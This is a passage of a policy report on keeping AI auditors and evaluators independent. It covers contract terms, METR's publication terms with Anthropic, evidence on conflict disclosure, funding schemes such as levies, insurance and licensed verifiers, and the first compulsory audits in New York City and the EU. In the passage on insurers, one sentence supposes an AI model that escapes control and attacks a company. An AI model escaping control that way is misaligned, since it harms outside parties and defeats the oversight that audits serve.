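Standard terms protect an evaluator from losing access because of a harsh report. If a developer gives every qualified evaluator the same access, it can't reward a lenient one with more. Brundage and colleagues argue that standard terms also make auditor shopping harder, because each auditor would have the same duty to report.

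*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says an agreement should cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment. The developer has legitimate reasons to restrict copies that leave the building, but if it can delete the notes, nobody can later check the report against them. A neutral third party could hold a sealed copy.

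Developers can follow standard terms and still make them nearly useless, for example by granting full access for only three days. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if developers give their findings little weight when making decisions. Contract terms can secure enough access and resources, but they can't make a developer act on the findings.

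#### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

In November 2025 OpenAI described the confidentiality and publication terms in its agreements with outside testers and published excerpts from the contracts. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information, not to influence the conclusions. It compensates testers with money or subsidised computing, and payment never depends on the results.

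The payment rule matches AEF-1. The rule on drafts is weaker because it describes OpenAI's purpose, which a tester can't verify. If OpenAI removes a sentence that is both proprietary and embarrassing, the tester can't tell which reason motivated the removal. A tester is better protected if it can tell readers that the company removed something and whether the removal affected the conclusions.

#### Three sets of terms at Anthropic

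Publication terms can differ greatly even between the same two organisations. METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, each under different terms.

The first was a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) drafted it without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR then signed off on the result. The second was a short review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would probably never have known if Anthropic had vetoed it.

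The third set of terms was better for readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. An auditor's right to publish its conclusions is therefore much less useful to outsiders if it can't also publish its reasons.

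METR's Frontier Risk Report offers a useful model for handling drafts. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits in response. This practice gives a developer time to point out mistakes but no power to delay the report.

Drug trials illustrate the risk of letting sponsors control publication. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the US drug regulator's files with what had appeared in journals. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. The study doesn't show whether the companies or the journals were responsible. But in 2006 Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues had found that half of a sample of 44 industry trial protocols from Denmark gave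 the sponsor ownership of the data, a right to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting articles mentioned these restrictions.

### Does disclosure make advice more honest?

AEF-1 relies on disclosure for most conflicts, so it matters whether disclosure works. The best-known evidence that it can backfire is *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore.

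Volunteers in the experiment guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if the guess was high, and only some of the volunteers they advised learned about this incentive.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
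|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4. The guessers became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase, so they earned less and their advisers earned more than they would have without disclosure. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, and may feel freer to mislead once they have given fair warning.

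The advisers were strangers to the guessers and had no professional reputation at stake, so the result may not carry over to an evaluator whose name appears on a public report. Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when recipients could also penalise a misleading adviser. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict tended to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. This is a good argument for requiring evaluators to disclose ties they could avoid, such as a consulting contract. It applies less to access dependence, which an evaluator of unreleased models can't refuse.

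Disclosure also affects readers unpredictably. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, even when the methods were rigorous. But when Leslie John and colleagues gave some reviewers at a medical journal the authors' conflict-of-interest statements, those reviewers rated the papers no differently from reviewers who hadn't seen the statements. The doctors may have adjusted too much and the reviewers too little, because readers can't judge from a bare statement of a conflict how large its effect might be. A statement such as "the developer chose the tests and removed two of our five findings" gives readers more useful information than "the developer provided support".

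### A weak contract, corrected

Northfield, an invented developer, hires Tern, an invented evaluator, to test a new model. The four clauses in the first draft of their contract all weaken Tern's independence, although each looks reasonable.

| Subject | First draft | Corrected clause |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Northfield will pay $200,000 on signing and $100,000 when it accepts the report. | Northfield will pay $200,000 on signing and $100,000 when Tern delivers the report, whatever the report concludes. |
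| Staff | Nobody on Tern's team may work for Northfield during the evaluation. | The lead evaluator must own no shares in Northfield or its competitors, and must not have worked for Northfield or discussed a job there in the past two years. Tern will disclose any such ties among the rest of the team. |
| Publication | Tern may publish with Northfield's approval, which Northfield will not unreasonably withhold. | Tern may publish 14 days after it sends Northfield a draft. Northfield may point out errors and redact trade secrets or dangerous details. Tern may disclose that it did so, and whether this affected the conclusions. |
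| Access | Northfield will give Tern the access it considers appropriate and may end it at any time. | Northfield will give Tern 30 working days with the version it plans to release, and the same access to its next two major models. It may end access only for a security breach, and Tern may publish the reason. |

The original payment clause lets Northfield hold back a third of the fee until the company is satisfied with the report, even though the clause doesn't mention results. The staff clause has the same gap as clause 2.4(5) of AEF-1, because it would allow a tester to leave Northfield on Friday and start evaluating its model on Monday.

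The word "unreasonably" protects Tern less than it seems to, because Tern might have to go to court to enforce it, and by then Northfield would have released the model. The corrected clause gives Northfield a deadline instead of a veto. Northfield could still abuse its right to redact, but readers would learn that it had made redactions.

The last correction reduces access dependence the most. It lowers q in the softening inequality, which is the amount by which a critical report raises Tern's chance of losing future work with Northfield. Tern can criticise the first model knowing that it will see the next two. By the third, however, it will again have to worry about renewal, because Northfield still chooses its own evaluator.

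## Who else could choose or pay the auditor?

Even with the corrected contract between Northfield and Tern, Northfield will choose its next evaluator, a weakness that better drafting can't remove. Someone else could choose or pay the evaluator, and these are separate decisions. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, count being chosen by the auditee and being paid by it as two different ways an auditor can be compromised.

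Who picks the auditor usually matters more than who pays. In the softening inequality, q is how much a harsh report raises the auditor's chance of losing its client. If a regulator picks the auditor, q falls almost to zero, even if the developer pays. If a charity pays but the developer picks, the auditor can still lose the charity's money by annoying the developer. Who pays also matters when the payer can delay the fee or set it too low for proper work.

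Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers, and the whole industry through a levy. They recommend none of these because there is so little evidence on how well they work. In January 2026 they called for progress towards an alternative by the end of the year. Proposals have multiplied since then, but the White House accord of September still left companies to hire their own auditors.

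### Taking the choice away from the developer

#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose an AI Assessment Fund, which would work like this:

1. Each leading developer pays in a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, or $1 in every $2,000.
2. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
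3. The fund sets out who qualifies as an assessor and which methods it accepts.
4. The fund picks an assessor for each developer and pays it.
5. After a set period, the assessor has to move to a different developer.

When the charge was proposed, the top companies' yearly capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. But a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company might pay very little, because it records the rent as a running cost rather than capital spending. A charge based on total AI spending would be harder to avoid.

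The larger weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A developer that disliked its report could stop contributing the next year. The fund would lose a tenth of its income if ten developers paid equal shares, or a quarter if only four did. Binding multi-year pledges would reduce this risk.

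The fund would also become the assessors' most important customer, so they would want to please the people who run it. If most of those people came from developers, assessors might still hesitate to write a harsh report.

#### A levy run by a regulator

A levy makes payment compulsory. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a fund administrator select, assign and pay the assessors. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for Humane Intelligence, which could earn money from such a fund.

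Their model for raising the money is the fee that funds the PCAOB, the US body that oversees financial auditors. The PCAOB sets a budget, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves it, and listed companies pay most of the cost in proportion to their market value. Some AI developers have no share price, so a regulator might base the fee on each developer's AI spending instead. If the budget were $100 million and three developers spent $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion on AI, they would pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million.

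Setting the budget first would protect auditors in a slump. If the three developers halved their spending, a contribution of 0.05% would raise half as much. Under the PCAOB's method, they would still owe $100 million between them. But a few rich companies would pay the whole levy, so each would have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller budget.

#### Developers that pay but cannot select

A simpler rule lets the developer pay its auditor directly but not choose it. Gujarat has used a version of this rule since 2015. A regulator would keep a list of approved auditors, appoint one for a fixed term and set the fee. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest. The developer would deposit the whole fee before work began, so it couldn't withhold the last payment.

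Stein and colleagues expect auditors appointed by a public body to compete on quality for their next appointment. They warn that public tendering is slow and that many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work that gives them a conflict of interest. A developer that can't choose its auditor can still offer the auditor a consulting contract or offer jobs to the auditor's staff, so the rules on non-audit services and cooling-off periods would still be needed.

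#### Random assignment

An official who appoints auditors might favour friends or give in to lobbying, and a lottery removes that discretion. Anthropic (2026) suggested in its policy framework for governments that an agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic offers this only as an option. It mainly recommends that the law require each developer to engage a qualified evaluator, which would leave the choice with the developer.

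Specialised evaluators are scarce, so a lottery could have few to choose from. Suppose a government has approved eight evaluators, and three of them can test for biological risks. If one of the three used to advise the developer and another is busy, only one is left. Approving more evaluators would help, but it might also let in weaker ones.

Ratings could also distort evaluators' work. If the agency rewards well-argued public reports, evaluators will put effort into writing them, and a report can be persuasive even when the testing was shallow. The agency would have a better basis for its ratings if a second team repeated some of the tests.

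### Customers and governments

#### Large customers

Twenty hospitals that plan to use the same model could jointly hire an evaluator and refuse to buy the model until the evaluator reports. The hospitals want an accurate answer because they will have to deal with the model's mistakes, and the developer, which wants the sale, has a reason to give the evaluator access.

If one hospital paid for an audit, others could wait for the result without paying, much as investors once shared photocopied credit ratings. But a government buys enough AI to pay for its own assessments. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health care and defence. Some developers would escape pressure from buyers because they have few business customers or haven't released a product.

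Customers also care most about harm to themselves. This matters less for household products, as Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in AI Frontiers. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their toasters, and toaster buyers want the test to be strict because a faulty toaster would burn them. An AI model that escapes control might attack a company that never bought it, so the model's customers would have much less reason to pay for a test of that risk.

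#### Direct government auditing

The government could also do the auditing itself. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, an American advocacy group, would have federal officials test models and inspect safety practices from the start. They would check that each developer follows its own safety framework and that the framework is good enough. Accredited private verifiers might add to this work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

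This takes both decisions away from the developer, but it needs many skilled people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. They call these estimates rough and based them on staffing in other industries, scaled to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The industry has grown a great deal since.

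Stein and colleagues would have public bodies handle tests that involve critical risks, sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision would cover company governance, standard benchmarks and most security work. This division would reduce the number of officials needed, but people who answer to politicians would make the most sensitive judgements, with the conflicts of interest that already affect government testing institutes.

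### Licensed private verifiers

Many American proposals combine private auditors with government licences. The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who calls it "regulatory markets". She applied it to AI in a 2023 paper with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In this model, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that promise to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which.

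For example, a government might decide that no AI model may give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus. One private regulator might enforce this by testing whether the model refuses such requests, and another by requiring checks on users. Either could change its methods within weeks of a new discovery, whereas a legislature might take years.

Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version that he calls private governance. A developer certified by an authorised private body would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary of the plan, meeting any one of the approved bodies' standards would be enough, which gives developers a reason to look for the easiest standard.

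Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which turned the idea into model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be three separate organisations. It also wants IVOs to examine models with their own tools instead of just checking the company's paperwork.

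#### The objection and the replies

Weil objects that developers would typically still pick and pay their IVOs, which would then compete on leniency, as he argues credit rating agencies did. He thinks protection from lawsuits adds to the problem, because developers would only have to do what the certificate requires and would lose the reason liability gives them to make any safety improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents.

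Supporters reply that the government can take away a lenient IVO's licence. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, says that competing verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that uses IVOs, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This would raise L, the auditor's loss if someone exposes a softened report.

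Weil answers that the government would need experts who could second-guess the IVOs' technical judgements, and that a government with such experts would have little reason to use IVOs. The second claim goes too far, because checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than doing them all. Stein and colleagues found that agencies that supervise private auditors have smaller staffs than those that audit directly. But the supervisors still need to be as skilled as the people they check.

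Revoking a licence is also a weak threat against rare disasters, because an IVO could do poor work for years before anything went wrong. Only about five companies would have to retain an IVO under the House bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. So few clients might support only two or three IVOs, and a government would hesitate to close one. Accounting had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen's collapse left four very large firms. In 2005 American prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges against one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because a conviction could have harmed innocent people.

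Fathom's own position partly supports Weil. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal because developers would hire their own auditors, and it accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. But the IVO model doesn't depend on developers choosing their auditors. A government could license several IVOs, assign them to developers and pay them from a levy, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest. The IVOs would still choose their own methods, and they would compete to impress the body that appoints them.

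### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance:

1. The law sets the minimum cover and checks that insurers can afford to pay claims.
2. An insurer assesses the developer or hires an evaluator to do so.
3. The insurer sets a price and conditions, such as better protection against theft of the model.
4. The insurer monitors the developer, and reassesses it after a major change such as a new frontier training run.
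5. If the developer is liable for harm, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit.

An evaluator hired by an insurer would work for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of a $500 million claim at 2% a year. The insurer expects to pay an average of $10 million a year and charges a little more. If the true chance is 4%, it will pay an average of $20 million a year. The insurer therefore has a good reason to want to hear about any problems before it sets the price.

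Insurers have paid for safety tests before. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, which began work in 1894, when electric wiring was new and dangerous. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars prevent crashes. An insurer may also value precautions that its customers neglect. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that making one house more fire-resistant also makes its neighbours safer, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the added safety of every house. An insurer that covers several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

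#### Few losses to learn from

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there have been few large claims against AI developers. Insurers would learn little from even several years without one. If the chance of a large claim is 2% a year, there is an 82% chance of having none in ten years. If it is 4% a year, the chance is still 66%. An insurer that charged half the correct price could therefore easily go a decade without a large claim and look well run.

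Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses, and that they charge more when they are unsure. His examples show that insurers will set a price without good data, but not that the price is accurate, and accurate pricing is what would make insurers good judges of an audit.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Most companies kept attacks quiet, so insurers couldn't tell how common or costly they were, and early policies mostly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had no good way to verify customers' precautions, so they priced the risk without doing much to reduce it.

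Insurers may also prefer not to examine their customers' systems. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains that an insurer that finds a weakness and doesn't act on it could face a claim itself. Customers fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute. A law that made insurance compulsory could also require customers to share that data.

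Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Those requests concern companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. If too few insurers were willing to cover frontier developers, the government would have to provide some of the insurance under a compulsory scheme.

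#### Harm beyond the policy's limit

An insurer pays only up to a limit. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion, and a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $10 million, or 1% of that. The insurer therefore has little reason to spend much on studying the risk that matters most.

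Weil accepts this limit. He says that for extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. He also suggests sharing the largest losses among all frontier developers, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at any reactor. The government could cover part of the rest.

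AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds. A developer would make regular payments to investors, and a separate company would hold the investors' money as collateral. If a catastrophe met the bond's definition, the investors would lose some or all of that money, so they would want a reliable assessment before buying. But the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as an AI catastrophe, and even a large bond market couldn't cover the worst cases. By one estimate that Weil quotes, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

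Finally, he argues that many precautions reduce both kinds of risk. Better protection against model theft, for example, prevents small losses and might also prevent a disaster. This is plausible for security and monitoring, but less convincing for dangers that arise only in much more capable models, because there may be no smaller claims beforehand to give warning.

#### Insurers want customers too

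Under Weil's scheme, the developer would still choose its insurer, and because there are so few frontier developers, each policy would be a valuable sale. A developer could therefore shop for an insurer that asks few questions. A careless insurer would eventually lose money, but by then the manager who won the account might have collected a bonus and left.

An insurer can also pass most of a loss to other insurers, and some large companies own the insurer that covers them. A law requiring insurance would have to make the insurer keep a substantial share of the risk and stop developers from insuring themselves. Insurers also have little reason to publish what they learn, since the information would help their competitors. Unless insurers had to disclose it, the public would know only that someone had agreed to insure the developer.

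Insurers can have the same ties to developers as other assessors. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was an early investor in the AI Underwriting Company. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. These ties don't show that the company favours Anthropic, but an insurer that audits developers needs the same rules on shares and former jobs as any other auditor.

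### An auditor of auditors

Whoever chooses the auditor, someone also has to check its work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them and inspect their audits. The non-profit could fine an auditor or withdraw its accreditation. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

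Such a body would raise p, the chance that someone exposes a softened report, but it wouldn't change who hires the auditor. American companies still choose their own financial auditors, and the PCAOB's inspectors still find careless audits.

Brundage and colleagues want a private body so that it can pay more than government salaries and compete with a rich industry for staff. A government would approve its standards, giving them legal weight. The money should come from several sources, the safest being a compulsory levy on developers, like the PCAOB's on listed companies. They suggest that, until such a body exists, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality. If AI companies fund these studies, the people checking the auditors would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

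The PCAOB also shows how politics can influence a body of this kind. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. In February 2026 the Trump administration gave it new leadership, and it has since been resetting its priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). New leaders may improve an institution, but an AI auditor that expected the rules to change with each president would have reason to follow politics in Washington as closely as it follows its clients.

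To limit this, Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and fill many of the seats with people from outside both AI and auditing. The United States seems unlikely to let foreign governments dismiss the people who oversee its AI auditors. Fixed terms, published inspection reports and regular reviews by the legislature's own auditors would be easier to achieve. Under the House bill, Congress's auditors would report to it each year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

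### Comparing the schemes

For compulsory audits of the most dangerous models, the strongest combination is probably a levy, an auditor that the developer doesn't choose, and inspectors who repeat some of the work. Insurance could add pressure where the harms are more ordinary. Every scheme also needs a legal right of access, because otherwise the developer still decides what the auditor sees. Apart from the Gujarat experiment, there is almost no direct evidence on these schemes, so the ratings below are judgements about incentives.

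| Scheme | Freedom from the auditee | Expertise | Stable money | Freedom from political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Poor | Good: it can hire specialists | Fair: depends on renewal | Good |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Fair: developers can stop paying | Good | Fair: falls in a slump | Good |
| Levy, with a regulator choosing | Good | Good if fees match the market | Good | Fair: politicians can cut the budget |
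| Developer pays, regulator chooses | Good if the fee is fixed | Fair: tendering is slow | Good while audits are compulsory | Fair: officials make the appointments |
| Random assignment | Good | Fair: few evaluators suit each test | Depends on who pays | Good once the list is settled |
| Insurer chooses and pays | Fair: the developer picks the insurer | Fair: few past losses to learn from | Good if cover is compulsory | Good |
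| Large customers choose and pay | Good | Fair: they know their own uses best | Poor: others can wait for the result | Good, unless the customer is a government |
| Direct government auditing | Good | Fair: needs hundreds of skilled staff | Fair: depends on yearly budgets | Poor |
| Licensed IVOs that developers choose | Poor, or fair with strong inspection | Good | Fair: very few clients | Fair: the government controls licences |
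| Auditor of auditors, added to another scheme | Helps expose leniency, but the developer may still choose | Fair: competes with developers for staff | Good with a levy | Fair: depends on who appoints the board |

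## What does the law require of AI auditors, and how have the first compulsory audits gone?

Most laws that require outside audits of AI let the audited company choose its auditor and require it to pay for the audit. They differ more in which ties between auditor and company they forbid, who may read the report and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. Companies have completed compulsory audits under two of these laws, New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's law on large online platforms. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of frontier developers starting in 2028.

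### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants. Since July 2023, employers that use such software for jobs in the city have had to commission a bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the software. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other government had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

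The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 40 of every 100 Hispanic women and 50 of every 100 white men, the highest rate of any group. The impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a bias audit is closer to an evaluation than to a financial audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

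#### Which auditors count as independent

*The Rules of the City of New York* disqualify an auditor that:

- is or ever was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, during the audit, with the tool's vendor or an employer that wants to use it;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

The ban on auditing a tool one helped to develop has no time limit, which makes it stricter than the two-year wait for certifiers of AI management systems. But it covers only that tool, so a consultancy that designed a vendor's other products could still audit the tool. The bans on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit, so an auditor could have worked for the vendor until the day before it began.

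The three bans also don't mention contingent fees, the hope of repeat business or the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. The city could try to cover these through a more general requirement that the auditor be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", but someone at the city would have to look into the auditor's finances.

The law requires employers to commission audits, but most of them rent their software from vendors, which also buy audits. One audit firm, ConductorAI, had completed audits for a few dozen vendors by early 2024, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). A vendor has more reason than any single employer to want a good result, because a low ratio could put off all its customers.

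When an employer does hire the auditor, usually neither has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the city being able to regulate local employers but not developers based elsewhere. The auditor therefore needs the vendor's cooperation, which the law doesn't require.

The city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. This freedom makes it easier for a vendor to find an auditor who will give it a flattering result.

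#### Few employers published an audit

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that a separate count found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

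These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also have paid for an audit and chosen not to post the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

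The definition of a covered tool gives employers much of this freedom. The law applies if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because they describe its role differently. ConductorAI co-founder Ben Fichter said many employers argue that their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions and so falls outside the law.

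Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have produced results that even, but employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the law does not protect an employer that publishes one. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

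Suppose, for example, that 100 employers commission audits, all honest and accurate, and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If 35 of those 40 then decide that their tool is out of scope and don't publish, 60 of the 65 audits the public sees (92%) have a ratio of 0.8 or higher, compared with 60% of all the audits.

#### What auditors reported

For a 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. They also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their products exempt.

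In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits carried out under the law. They list the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups among the aspects of the tests that need attention. Their audit firm, Eticas.ai, has built software to automate these audits, so it could gain customers if other cities passed similar laws.

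#### Who checked the auditors

New York doesn't license its bias auditors or inspect their files. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The findings, as set out for employers in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), cover the law's first two years:

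- The city's helpline sent 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring software to the wrong place, and none of those calls reached the department.
- The department checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.
- The department didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

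An auditor in New York had little reason to fear being caught softening a report, because the department missed problems that another public body could find in the published documents. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and plans to ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

The Comptroller's figures measure compliance with the law, so they don't show that any auditor was biased. The law's other weaknesses make auditor bias hard to study. Even strict rules on auditors' finances would have achieved little while employers could decide whether they needed an audit.

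### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an audit, at least once a year, of how they meet their duties under the law. The requirement applies to those that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their duties range from handling users' complaints to assessing whether recommendation algorithms spread illegal content or harm elections.

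#### What Article 37 requires

The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Article 37 of the DSA then sets three specific tests of independence:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The auditor may not audit the same platform under this law for more than ten years in a row.
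- The fee may not depend on the result.

The promise about future work goes further than New York's rules, but the ban covers only services related to the audited matters. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, did the first DSA audits for Meta and Google. It was already the financial auditor of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet, which the DSA allows. EY therefore could have lost much more than its DSA fee if either client left, although it also had a large reputation to protect.

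Article 37 also gives auditors a right of access that evaluators of frontier models usually lack. The platform must provide all relevant data, open its premises and answer questions, and it may not hamper the audit or unduly influence the auditor. A platform can still be slow or unhelpful, but it can't legally deny a strict auditor access.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that laws don't always require companies to disclose audit reports, which slows the development of public knowledge about how to audit. The DSA requires platforms to publish each audit report within three months of receiving it. They may remove confidential details from the public version, but regulators get the full text. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain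 what it will change, or why it won't follow a recommendation.

These rules make it hard for a platform to hide a bad report, but the platform can still replace the auditor the following year. No European body licenses DSA auditors or routinely inspects their work, and the law sets no fine for careless auditors. But the Commission can investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, so auditors face some risk that an official inquiry will contradict their reports.

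#### The first reports

Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. KPMG audited TikTok, and EY audited Meta and Google. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a small company that specialises in assessing algorithms.

Several auditors gave negative conclusions on particular duties, so being paid by the platform didn't lead them to approve everything. But many of the duties are easy to check and leave little room for bias, such as having a complaints form or publishing a database of advertisements. Auditors have a much harder time judging whether a company has done enough about its effects on elections or children's mental health, because nobody has agreed on what "enough" means. Audits of frontier developers will probably have the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

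Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was defensible because a private firm's opinion could interfere with an official case, but it was also the choice least likely to upset the client or the regulator. As a result, readers of those reports got no independent judgement on some of the matters that worried the Commission most.

In 2021, before the law passed, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that a few very rich platforms could capture the firms that audit them. Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann argued in 2024 that traditional auditors could reduce ambitious ideas about auditing algorithms to standard procedures, carried out on tight deadlines through layers of subcontractors. Neither paper measured whether the published audits were too lenient. Someone would have to repeat a sample of the audits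 to find out, as the researchers did with chimney readings in Gujarat.

### Laws and bills for frontier AI

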